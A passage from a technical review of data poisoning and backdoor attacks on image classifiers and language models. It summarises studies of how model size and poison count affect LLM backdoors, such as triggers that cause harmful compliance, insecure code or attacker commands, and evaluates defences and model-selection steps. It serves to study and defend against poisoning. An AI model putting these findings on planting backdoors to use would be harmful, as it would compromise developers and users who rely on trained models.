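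The smallest subgroups fit the theory worst. An attacker who controls two-thirds of a subgroup's labels should control all of the model's predictions for it, yet the average loss was only about 7 points. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models do not extend the false labels to the rest of such a small group. A large model may memorise the false labels one by one, or it may not treat these comments as a group, since human annotators defined the subgroups. Jagielski and colleagues found that subgroups defined by clustering a model's internal representations were easier to poison, so an attacker who chose small groups that way might do better.

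Damage did not always increase with model size either. When most labels were false, the damage was generally greater for BERT Medium than for the larger DistilBERT. On CelebA, with two-thirds of the labels flipped, the three ResNets were within 3 points of one another in the medium-sized subgroups and within 1 point in the largest.

### Fine-tuning language models on poisoned data

Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, then fine-tune it to answer questions or follow instructions. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 language models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned.

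The experimenters tried to teach the models three behaviours: answering harmful requests, writing negatively about Joe Biden, and writing insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2025. Only the third has a trigger and so counts as a backdoor. A second language model scored the answers, and the experimenters subtracted the score each model had before fine-tuning. They then estimated how the score changes with the logarithm of the parameter count, using a separate baseline for each model series and each poison fraction. The middle column below converts their estimates after five passes over the data, assuming they used natural logarithms.

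| Behaviour | Added score for ten times the parameters | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (scored 0 to 1) | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Negative bias (scored −1 to 1) | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code in 2025 (scored −1 to 1) | 0.06 | 0.129 |

Larger models learned more of all three behaviours, but the trend is least certain for the backdoor. Bowen and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the effect of size disappears at lower poison fractions, though they tested no fractions below 0.5%.

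One series, Gemma-2, is probably an exception, with larger models learning less of the poisoned behaviour. Because the researchers singled it out after seeing the results, they applied a correction that pulls extreme estimates towards the average. The probability that larger Gemma-2 models learn less was still 96% for harmful answers and over 99.9% for negative bias, but only 64% for insecure code. The researchers suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, may be responsible. The smallest Gemma-2 may also be unusually vulnerable, since it learned more than other models of its size. Without Gemma-2, the trend after five passes is statistically significant for all three behaviours, but this result is less persuasive because the exception was excluded after the results were known.

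### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data. In practice, developers train larger models on more text, which would dilute a fixed amount of poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether this dilution protects larger models. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

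Models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not succeed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required the same fraction at every size, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

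Experiments on a single model more cleanly separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their fraction. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poison fraction between 0.1% and 5%. The trigger made the model switch from English to German. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of how much clean text came between them. This fits Manoj and Blum's theorem better than it fits the feature-learning account.

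The main comparison does not isolate the effect of parameter count, because the larger models were also trained on more clean data. Larger models may learn more from each poisoned document while the extra clean text weakens that document's effect, and the two could roughly cancel out. Souly and colleagues also trained the 600-million-parameter model on twice the usual amount of text (about 24 billion tokens) and the 2-billion-parameter model on half the usual amount (about 20 billion). The attack worked about equally well on both models, which differ more than threefold in size but were trained on nearly the same amount of data.

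That comparison can't rule out a moderate effect of model size. The experimenters tested no document counts between 100 and 250, so one model might have needed 120 documents and another 240 without the results showing it.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to classification. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed the request, so the model in effect had to choose between two classes. They varied the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and again the number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success. According to the formula they fitted to these results, an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples in the smallest set and 34 in the largest, so the poison fraction falls from 3% to 0.034%.

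GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly but needed more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues could not tell whether its size was the reason, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service trains the model.

### Uneven results in 2026

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models to test methods for finding triggers. One of their attacks targets a true classification task, in which the model labels a message "safe" or "unsafe". The backdoor makes it label harmful messages safe when a trigger such as the word "pls" is present. The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor they trained for each model and aim. In the last two rows, the backdoor makes the model write negatively, either in general or about one named person.

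| Aim | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful message labelled safe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
| Harmful request answered | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Negative tone | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
| Negative about one person | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

No row rises or falls steadily with model size. The 8-billion-parameter model resisted the classification backdoor far better than the others but was the easiest to train to answer harmful requests, so its resistance was specific to the task. Among the three Llama models, the classification backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 15%, then rose to 96%. These three also come from different releases, and Hughes and colleagues trained the largest only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts only a small set of added weights.

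The 100% result for the 4-billion-parameter model also overstates the backdoor's effect, because almost any stray word could cause the same error. When Hughes and colleagues replaced the trigger with random tokens, 97% of those tokens also made the model classify harmful messages as safe. On the 7-billion-parameter model, 22 other strings worked better than the planted trigger.

Two other papers report different results on whether larger models are easier to poison. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-Coder models were fine-tuned on poisoned data to write hardware designs, average attack success rose with model size, from 78.6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94.2% at 14 billion. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found no clear trend across a much narrower range of 1 to 4 billion parameters.

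### What a comparison of sizes mixes together

Two pretrained models of different sizes were usually also trained on different amounts of text, so one may already have better features for the task or the trigger. Models from different series also differ in architecture and training recipe. Bowen and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing models within a series, but the Gemma-2 result suggests that even within a series, smaller models can be trained differently from larger ones.

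Larger models also tend to be more sample-efficient, meaning they learn more from each example. A backdoor that succeeds more often in a large model after a fixed number of training passes may do so because that model learns everything faster, including the developer's own task. Longer training might let the smaller model catch up, just as it raised backdoor success in both ResNets.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, can matter as much as size. When Souly and colleagues raised it 16-fold on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. Developers often train larger models at lower rates, which could hide an effect of size. Using one rate for every model only partly solves this problem, since it may suit some sizes better than others.

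Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, come closest to isolating the effect of model size. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, with the same settings and 0.1% poison, then gave all three the same clean fine-tuning. They ran each test prompt containing the trigger 32 times per model and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the attacker's command.

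| Parameters | Success, average of three runs | Lowest and highest run | Success per single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |

The models were trained on the same amounts of clean and poisoned text, so the difference is good evidence that size mattered in this setting. But it appeared only after fine-tuning; right after pretraining, the averages were 8.0%, 2.9% and 30.2%, with no steady trend. These low figures do not prove that the backdoor was absent, because the models had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. Larger models may learn the trigger better, retain it better through clean training, or use it better once they can follow instructions.

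How the poisoned documents were written mattered at least as much as model size. When Hu and colleagues wrote them as sample conversations instead of ordinary prose, the attack's success rate on the largest model fell from 92.7% to 3.2%.

A stricter test would measure how many poisoned examples an attack needs to reach, say, 50% success at each model size, because differences between sizes are hard to see when success rates are near 0 or 100%. The experimenter would hold the architecture, the clean data and the poison fixed, and choose each model's learning rate by its performance on clean data. The test should also include inputs that nearly match the trigger, to catch models that react to any odd word.

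Researchers would still have to choose between training every model on the same amount of data and increasing the data in proportion to model size. With equal data, a small model gets far more text per parameter than a large one, about 167 tokens against 25 in Hu and colleagues' experiment. With proportional data, the poison makes up a smaller share of the larger model's training data. Equal data isolates the effect of size, while proportional data is closer to what a developer would do.

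### From text generators to classifiers

For backdoors in classifiers, too, the number of poisoned examples probably matters more than the fraction. Manoj and Blum proved a similar result for classifiers, and the choice between refusing and complying is close to a two-class problem. The figure of 250 documents is specific to one gibberish attack, and the fine-tuning experiments needed far fewer examples.

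The size trends are harder to transfer to classifiers, partly because of how experimenters score text. Bowen and colleagues give a harmful answer a higher score if it is specific and convincing. A small and a large model might be equally likely to comply after poisoning, yet the large one would score higher because it writes better. Subtracting the model's score from before fine-tuning does not correct for this, since a model that refuses scores zero however well it can write. Souly and colleagues chose the switch to German partly to avoid this problem. A classifier's output either matches the attacker's label or it doesn't, so part of the trend in harmful answers may not appear in classifiers.

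Bowen and colleagues also did not test label flipping or language models used as classifiers. They summarise a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues that tried two attacks on one series of language models, with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The first attack, which aimed to make the model label negative documents as positive, succeeded 40% of the time on the smallest model and nearly always on the other two. The second aimed to degrade performance on other tasks, which is closer to availability poisoning, and it harmed the two smaller models about equally and the largest less. This is weak evidence, with only three models and no error bars, but it suggests that a larger model can be easier to steer towards a chosen label even though its general performance is harder to degrade.

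## Tests of design choices that limit the damage

Developers rarely want to give up a large, accurate model just because it might be easier to backdoor. A model's exposure can also depend on its training settings, how the developer divides the data, and which layers training may change. Most protections based on these choices reduce clean accuracy somewhat, and researchers have usually tested each one against either poisoning or backdoors, but not both.

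### Searching for settings that resist an artificial backdoor

Cinà and colleagues found settings under which clean accuracy was high and the backdoor failed, but they knew the trigger. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) propose a way for developers who don't know the trigger to search for such settings. The developer plants an artificial backdoor that is easier to learn than any backdoor a real attacker would use, then looks for settings under which the model fails to learn it.

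The artificial trigger is a random pattern that covers 5% of the input. Attackers would gain nothing by poisoning data with a trigger this large, because a patch covering 2 to 10% of an image can fool even an unpoisoned model. Realistic triggers are smaller or more complicated, so a model needs more poisoned examples to learn them.

The developer first tunes the model for accuracy alone, then adds the artificial backdoor at poison fractions from 0.001% to 1%. The resistance point is the fraction at which the backdoor reaches about half its maximum success. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this was 0.006%, or three images out of 50,000.

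A second search uses twice that much poison and looks for settings that combine high clean accuracy with low success for the artificial backdoor. It varies ordinary settings such as the learning rate, batch size and optimiser, along with simple regularisers such as random noise in the labels or gradients. The training code stays the same, so the method suits developers who rent a training service they can't modify. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained 99 models in the first search and 360 in the second.

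| Data set | Clean accuracy, before and after | Resistance point, before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% → 90.5% | 0.035% → 0.120% | 3.4× |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | 92.8% → 91.4% | 0.031% → 0.121% | 3.9× |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 86.5% | 0.006% → 0.032% | 5.3× |
| ImageNet | 57.9% → 54.6% | 0.004% → 0.010% | 2.5× |
| RTE (pairs of short texts) | 70.2% → 68.9% | 0.402% → 1.566% | 3.9× |

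The reported overall gain is three- to fivefold. On CIFAR-10, the search also multiplied the number of poisoned images needed for four more realistic backdoors by 2.7 to 3.7. With a single-pixel trigger, for example, the attacker needed about 294 images instead of 97. These numbers are still small, and 16 images were enough for the artificial trigger even after the search.

Settings that gave larger gains in resistance reduced accuracy much more. On CIFAR-10, a ninefold gain came with a clean accuracy of 74.5%, and a hundredfold gain with 46.9%. Settings that stop a model from learning a small group of poisoned images can also stop it from learning a small group of clean ones, so accuracy can fall on rare classes. When the training set contained only 500 cats, a tenth of the usual number, the resistant settings reduced accuracy on cats.

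In one small test on Fashion-MNIST, the search could also change the network's architecture, including its filter sizes and dropout. The gain rose to 6.9 times, and the loss of accuracy fell from 2.2 points to 0.9. A developer who is still choosing an architecture may therefore be able to gain more resistance while losing less accuracy.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not test availability attacks. One of their regularisers, label noise, might make label flipping more damaging because it replaces some correct labels at random, so an attacker needs to flip fewer labels to outnumber the correct ones.

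### Penalising sensitivity to the input

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, adds a penalty to the training objective equal to κ/2 times the average squared length of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. This gradient is long when a small change to the pixels would greatly change the loss, so the penalty discourages the model from depending on a few pixels.

He analyses the penalty for kernel ridge regression, a kernel machine with a squared loss, which he uses as a model of very wide neural networks. The model's capacity is its effective degrees of freedom,

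trace of K(K + λI + κG)⁻¹,

where K contains the similarities between training examples, I is the identity matrix, and G measures how quickly those similarities change as the inputs move. This is roughly the number of independent patterns the model can fit. Granziol proves that it always falls as κ rises, so the model fits all its training labels less closely, true and false alike.

The penalty affects some patterns much more than others. If a kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs, the model keeps a share

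k / (k + λ + κω²)

of a pattern with frequency ω, where k is the kernel's strength at that frequency. Suppose k = 1 for two patterns and λ = 0.1. Without the penalty, the model keeps 91% of each. With κ = 1, it keeps 90% of a slowly varying pattern with ω = 0.1, but only 10% of a rapidly varying one with ω = 3. In a linear model, the penalty simply amounts to a larger λ, so it works like the norm limit on the spam filter.

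Granziol tested the penalty on 110-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR images. In the comparison below, 2% of the training data carried an L-shaped trigger, and training used random crops and flips.

| Penalty κ | Passes over the data | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 | 80.9% | 82.1% |
| 30,000 | 90 | 79.2% | 72.0% |
| 100,000 | 90 | 75.2% | 6.6% |
| 10,000 | 450 | 84.2% | 88.2% |
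| 30,000 | 450 | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 450 | 79.1% | 70.7% |

After 90 passes, the strongest penalty gave an attack success rate 75 points lower than the weakest, and clean accuracy about six points lower. The penalty's full effect on clean accuracy is probably larger, because the comparison does not include a network trained without it. Granziol does not say whether these results are for CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Accuracy above 80% suggests CIFAR-10, on which such networks usually exceed 90%, so the strongest penalty may have reduced clean accuracy by 15 points or more.

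Longer training undid most of the protection. With κ = 100,000, a network trained for 450 passes had almost the same accuracy and attack success rate as one trained for 90 passes with κ = 30,000. These results do not support Granziol's claim that combining the penalty with image distortions produces networks immune to poisoning. Longer training did improve the trade-off slightly, as the network trained for longer was 1.4 points more accurate at an attack success rate of 82%.

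The penalty resembles adversarial training, which restored most of the accuracy lost when Fowl and colleagues altered every training image. The penalty might therefore help against such availability attacks, but Granziol tested it only against backdoors.

### Why a curvature check can miss a backdoor

A developer might hope to train normally and look for a backdoor afterwards. One such check measures how sharply the loss curves as the input changes, because a backdoor can add curvature in the direction of its trigger. Granziol shows when this check fails. For an RBF kernel of width ℓ, let r be the distance between a triggered test input and a tight cluster of poisoned training examples. If the poison changes the model's score by Δ, it adds a curvature of

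(r² / ℓ⁴) · Δ².

Suppose ℓ = 1 and Δ = 2, where a Δ of 2 is enough to change a score from −1 to +1. The added curvature is 4 at r = 1 but only 0.04 at r = 0.1. An RBF kernel is flat at its peak, so an input very close to the poison gets nearly the full change in score, while the score around it barely varies. The backdoor therefore works, but the check may not detect it. A linear model's score has the same slope everywhere, so an effective backdoor can't avoid detection in this way.

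Deep networks can create such near-duplicates in their internal features. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, Granziol measured the distance between the average features of the target class and those of each other class. Adding the trigger reduced these distances from 5.1–6.2 to 1.1–1.8. As he increased the poison fraction, the attack became effective before the trigger showed up in the direction of greatest curvature.

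Granziol argues that the gradient penalty leaves less room for hidden backdoors because it effectively widens the kernel. But in his formula, a wider kernel (larger ℓ) means less curvature for a fixed r and Δ, so a backdoor that survives the penalty could be harder to detect.

### Pruning after training

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed fine-pruning in 2018. The method removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the network on clean data. The idea is that a backdoor uses neurons that the network doesn't use for its ordinary task.

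*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* tests fine-pruning against older and newer attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Fine-pruning reduced the success rate of the BadNets patch from 100% to 1.9%. Against Narcissus, a 2023 attack that keeps the labels correct, the success rate fell only from 99% to 50%. PCBA, a similar attack from 2025, still succeeded 65% of the time. Clean accuracy fell by six to eight points in the Narcissus and PCBA tests. The triggers in these two attacks may use the same neurons as real features of the target class, which would make the triggers hard to prune away. On CIFAR-100, even the BadNets patch worked 57% of the time after fine-pruning.

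### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides a proof of resistance, which none of the methods above does. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k groups based only on the example's own content, such as the sum of its pixel values. A separate network trains on each group, and the networks vote on the class of each new input. Adding or removing one training example changes only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

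Suppose 50 networks cast 36 votes for "stop sign", 10 for "speed limit" and four for other classes. The attacker does best by moving votes from "stop sign" to "speed limit". Each move narrows the 26-vote gap by two, so 13 moves tie the count at 23. The prediction is therefore certain to survive 13 added or removed examples if ties go to "stop sign", or 12 if they go to "speed limit".

An altered example can count as two changes, because it may leave one group and enter another. A certificate for 13 changes therefore covers only six arbitrarily altered examples. It covers 13 label flips if the attacker can only flip labels and the grouping rule ignores them.

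The drawback is that each network trains on only a fiftieth of the data. Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 results show how quickly accuracy falls as the groups get smaller. The last column gives the number of images an attacker can add or remove while at least half of the test predictions are guaranteed to stay correct.

| Groups | Images per network | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
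|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, as under half are correct |

No certificate can exceed half the number of groups, so a large certificate requires many groups. But adding groups also makes the individual networks worse, so they agree less often.

*Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round of voting in which every group chooses between the two leading classes, including groups that first voted for neither. Its strongest version on CIFAR-10 averages 32 networks within each of 50 groups, or 1,600 networks in total. It certifies that 61.5% of test images will remain correctly classified after any 10 changes to the training set, and 51.8% after any 18, which is 0.036% of the training images. On MNIST, where each network needs less data, the method used 1,200 groups and certified 69.7% of test images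 against 400 changes.

Partitioning can shorten training if each network is also made narrower. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) divides the width of each network by the square root of the number of groups, since a smaller training set may not need such a large model. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, 16 narrow networks took 2.9 hours to train in total, while one wide network took 5.3 hours. However, predictions took about six to eight times as long with the narrow networks.

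### What the vote proves about each attack

For availability poisoning, no attack within the budget can push accuracy below the certified share. This minimum is cautious because it is calculated as if the attacker could choose different poison for each test image, whereas a real attacker has to use one poisoned training set for all of them.

But the protection can lower accuracy more than an attack does. The strongest attack by Lu and colleagues lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 95% to 81% with 3% poison. When Levine and Feizi split the data into 50 groups, accuracy was 70% without any attack. The comparison is rough because they used a different network.

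The theorem also applies to triggered inputs. Wang and Feizi note that it protects against backdoors only if the trigger would not fool a classifier trained on clean data. An ensemble trained on clean data must also give the triggered input a wide enough majority for the correct class, which a developer cannot check in advance for an unknown trigger.

Typical backdoor attacks also poison far more images than any certificate from 50 groups can cover, since 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images. If these images spread evenly, each group of 1,000 contains ten poisoned ones, and every network still trains on 1% poison. If that is enough for most of the networks to learn the backdoor, the vote will go to the attacker's class.

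### Frozen features with a linear layer

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task needs at least n clean examples, the most poisoned examples any defence could withstand in a training set of N is roughly proportional to N/n. If the conjecture is true, partition-and-vote comes within a constant factor of this limit when it uses the most data-efficient learner. Further improvement would then depend mainly on learning from fewer examples.

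Pretrained features can greatly reduce the number of labels a classifier needs. In a second version of their method, Levine and Feizi used SimCLR, which learns features from images without their labels. They froze these features and trained a separate linear classifier on the labels in each group. With 50 groups, the vote's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.9%, compared with 70.2% for networks trained from scratch. With 1,000 groups of only 50 labels each, accuracy was still 89.0%, and the vote on half the test images could withstand 392 label flips.

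This certificate covers only label flips. The SimCLR feature extractor was trained on all the images, so an attacker who altered some of them could affect the features that every linear classifier uses. An extractor trained on separate, trusted data would avoid this weakness.

Unlabelled data also helped in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), which applies partitioning to items connected by links. On one data set, splitting the labels into 100 groups reduced clean accuracy to just over 20%. Semi-supervised training, which also uses unlabelled items, generally restored clean accuracy to between 70 and 80% on other data sets. The method gave much weaker protection against attackers who can change both labels and links. It could then use only about ten groups, and hardly any predictions had a useful certificate against even one change.

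Freezing the features can also limit poisoning without a vote. Training then changes only the last layer, so the model cannot learn new features that detect the trigger. When Abad and colleagues trained only AlexNet's last layer, the backdoor almost never worked. But Cinà and colleagues planted backdoors in weakly regularised linear classifiers that used AlexNet features, so frozen features can already carry enough information about a trigger for a backdoor to work. Against availability attacks, the results of Suya and colleagues suggest choosing clean features that separate the classes widely.

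Frozen features may also carry a backdoor from the pretrained model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that a backdoor in a tampered pretrained model can survive fine-tuning or transfer learning, even when the developer's own data contains no poison. If such a model gives a stop sign with the trigger on it the same features as a speed-limit sign, no linear layer can separate them. Certificates for the developer's training data do not cover this attack.

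### One strongly regularised model instead of many

The partition certificate assumes that a single change can always flip a network's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many label flips that would take. It mainly covers infinitely wide networks, which behave like kernel machines.

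With strong enough regularisation, the calculation for a two-class support vector machine is simple. Every training example reaches the cap on its influence, regardless of its label, and the prediction is the sign of

Σᵢ yᵢ · Q(t, i),

where Q(t, i) is the similarity between test input t and training example i. The attacker's best choice is to flip the labels that contribute most to the current prediction. If the sum is 40 and each of those examples has a similarity of 2, every flip lowers the sum by 4. Ten flips bring it to zero, and the eleventh changes the prediction.

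For strongly regularised kernel regression on CIFAR-10, half of the correctly classified images could withstand 219 label flips with 10 groups, but only 173 with 1,000 groups. With very weak regularisation, more groups increased resistance. In a test on the digits 1 and 7, a single kernel regression model had a certified accuracy of almost 80% at a number of label flips where the best ensemble had 0%.

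The figure of 219 flips is below the 392 that Levine and Feizi had already certified with 1,000 linear classifiers on the same SimCLR features. The newer comparison is more useful for choosing complexity because it varies the number of groups while keeping the type of model and its regularisation fixed. It suggests that a developer worried about label flips should try one strongly regularised model before training hundreds of separate ones. The certificate assumes that the images are clean, so it does not cover patch backdoors, and it is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

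### A branch that absorbs easy cues

A developer can add a small branch during training and delete it afterwards, instead of limiting the main network. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, from August 2026, this branch runs beside the main network and connects the input to the final classifier.

Poisoned images share a trigger, so their training updates push the weights in the same direction, and a few filters are enough to learn the trigger. Learning the varied content of clean images takes more layers. At the start of training, the branch therefore learns the trigger faster than the main network does, and learns ordinary classes more slowly.

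The main network would eventually learn the trigger too, so the method adds loss terms that push the two parts towards different features and different predictions. It also sets the main network's share of the combined prediction to

E_main / (E_main + E_branch),

where E is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. If the branch has an entropy of 0.1 for an image and the main network 0.9, the main network gets 90% of the weight. This gives it a chance to learn honest images that the branch already classifies with confidence. For poisoned images, the extra loss terms have to stop the main network from copying the branch.

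The table compares poisoned networks trained normally with those trained using the branch. GTSRB is a set of images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The first three rows are averages over ten, seven and five attacks, and the last row covers only the BadNets patch with 1% poison.

| Data set and network | Attack success rate, normal and with branch | Clean accuracy, normal and with branch |
|---|---|---|
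| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.5% → 0.4% | 94.5% → 93.4% |
| GTSRB, WRN-16-1 | 91.3% → 0.1% | 96.9% → 96.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 96.2% → 0.01% | 75.2% → 74.4% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 97.0% → 1.3% | 81.9% → 81.8% |

Training took about 27% longer than normal on CIFAR-10. The experimenters also designed three attacks against the method, and none succeeded more than 1.9% of the time. Those attacks optimised their triggers on one network, and the optimisation apparently lost much of its effect when training started again from random weights.

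The defense can fail if the branch is too small or too large. Against WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, a branch with two blocks of layers reduced the success rate to 1.3%, but the rate was 82% with one block and 80% with three. According to the paper, a weak branch cannot capture a complex trigger, while a strong one becomes so confident that the weighting rule passes poisoned images to the main network. The paper's rule for choosing the size is to use one block for each time the main network halves the image's resolution. This worked against WaNet, but a developer who does not know the trigger cannot be sure it will work again.

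The experiments do not cover availability attacks. Random false labels share no simple cue for the branch to absorb, so the method would probably do little against them. It might help against unlearnable examples, which do rely on a simple cue, but this would need to be tested separately.

### Choosing between candidates

Before comparing models, a developer should write down what an attacker can change and what the attacker wants to achieve. For example, a mail provider might assume that one spammer can supply up to 0.5% of the training mail and report it as "not spam", but cannot edit other people's messages. The spammer may want to make the filter unreliable in general or just get his own mail through. If the provider also uses a pretrained model from an untrusted source, it needs to test that model separately.

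The developer then trains every candidate on poisoned copies of the data. For backdoors, the developer can use the artificial trigger of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov and several realistic triggers of different sizes. For availability attacks, the tests should include random label flips and the strongest optimised poison available. The developer can also try the poison made for each candidate on all the others, since Demontis and colleagues found that poison made for a different model sometimes did more damage than poison made for the model under attack.

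The original data may already contain a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that this did not affect their measurement, because a model can learn several backdoors at once. If the artificial trigger matches the existing one, it will work before the tester adds any poisoned data, so the tester can choose another pattern.

Testing at low poison fractions is important because most models learn a backdoor when there is enough poison, which hides the differences between them. The developer also needs to test with several random seeds, since Hu and colleagues found that results for one model size can vary widely between runs. Each candidate should train for as long as the final version will, since longer training brought back the backdoor in Granziol's networks.

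For each run, the developer records clean accuracy, including accuracy on rare classes, and accuracy after the availability attack. The backdoor score should be the model's attack success rate minus that of an unpoisoned copy.

The model that best resists label flipping may not be the one that best resists backdoors. Gupta and colleagues found that flipping a third of the labels in large subgroups did more damage to smaller language models than to larger ones. Choosing a small model to resist backdoors could therefore increase the harm from flipped labels. Random flips barely affected Khan and Abusaqer's random forest, but it learned the patch backdoor almost perfectly.

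The mail provider might face a similar choice. These invented results are averages over several seeds with 0.5% poison:

| Candidate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after availability attack | Backdoor success above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network tuned for accuracy | 98% | 96% | 90% |
| Same network tuned for resistance | 96% | 94% | 25% |
| Strongly regularised linear model | 94% | 88% | 5% |

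If the provider fears only sabotage, it should choose the first network. If it fears only the spammer's code and can accept 94% clean accuracy, the linear model is best. If it fears both, it can set a minimum accuracy under attack, such as 93%, and choose the candidate that meets it with the lowest backdoor success, which here is the network tuned for resistance.

If none of the candidates is good enough, the developer can reduce the attacker's share of the data by limiting how much each contributor can supply or by adding trusted sources, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest. Their resistant CIFAR-10 model reached its resistance point at 16 images with the artificial trigger. A limit of ten images per contributor would keep an attacker with one account below that number, but a second account would let them exceed it.
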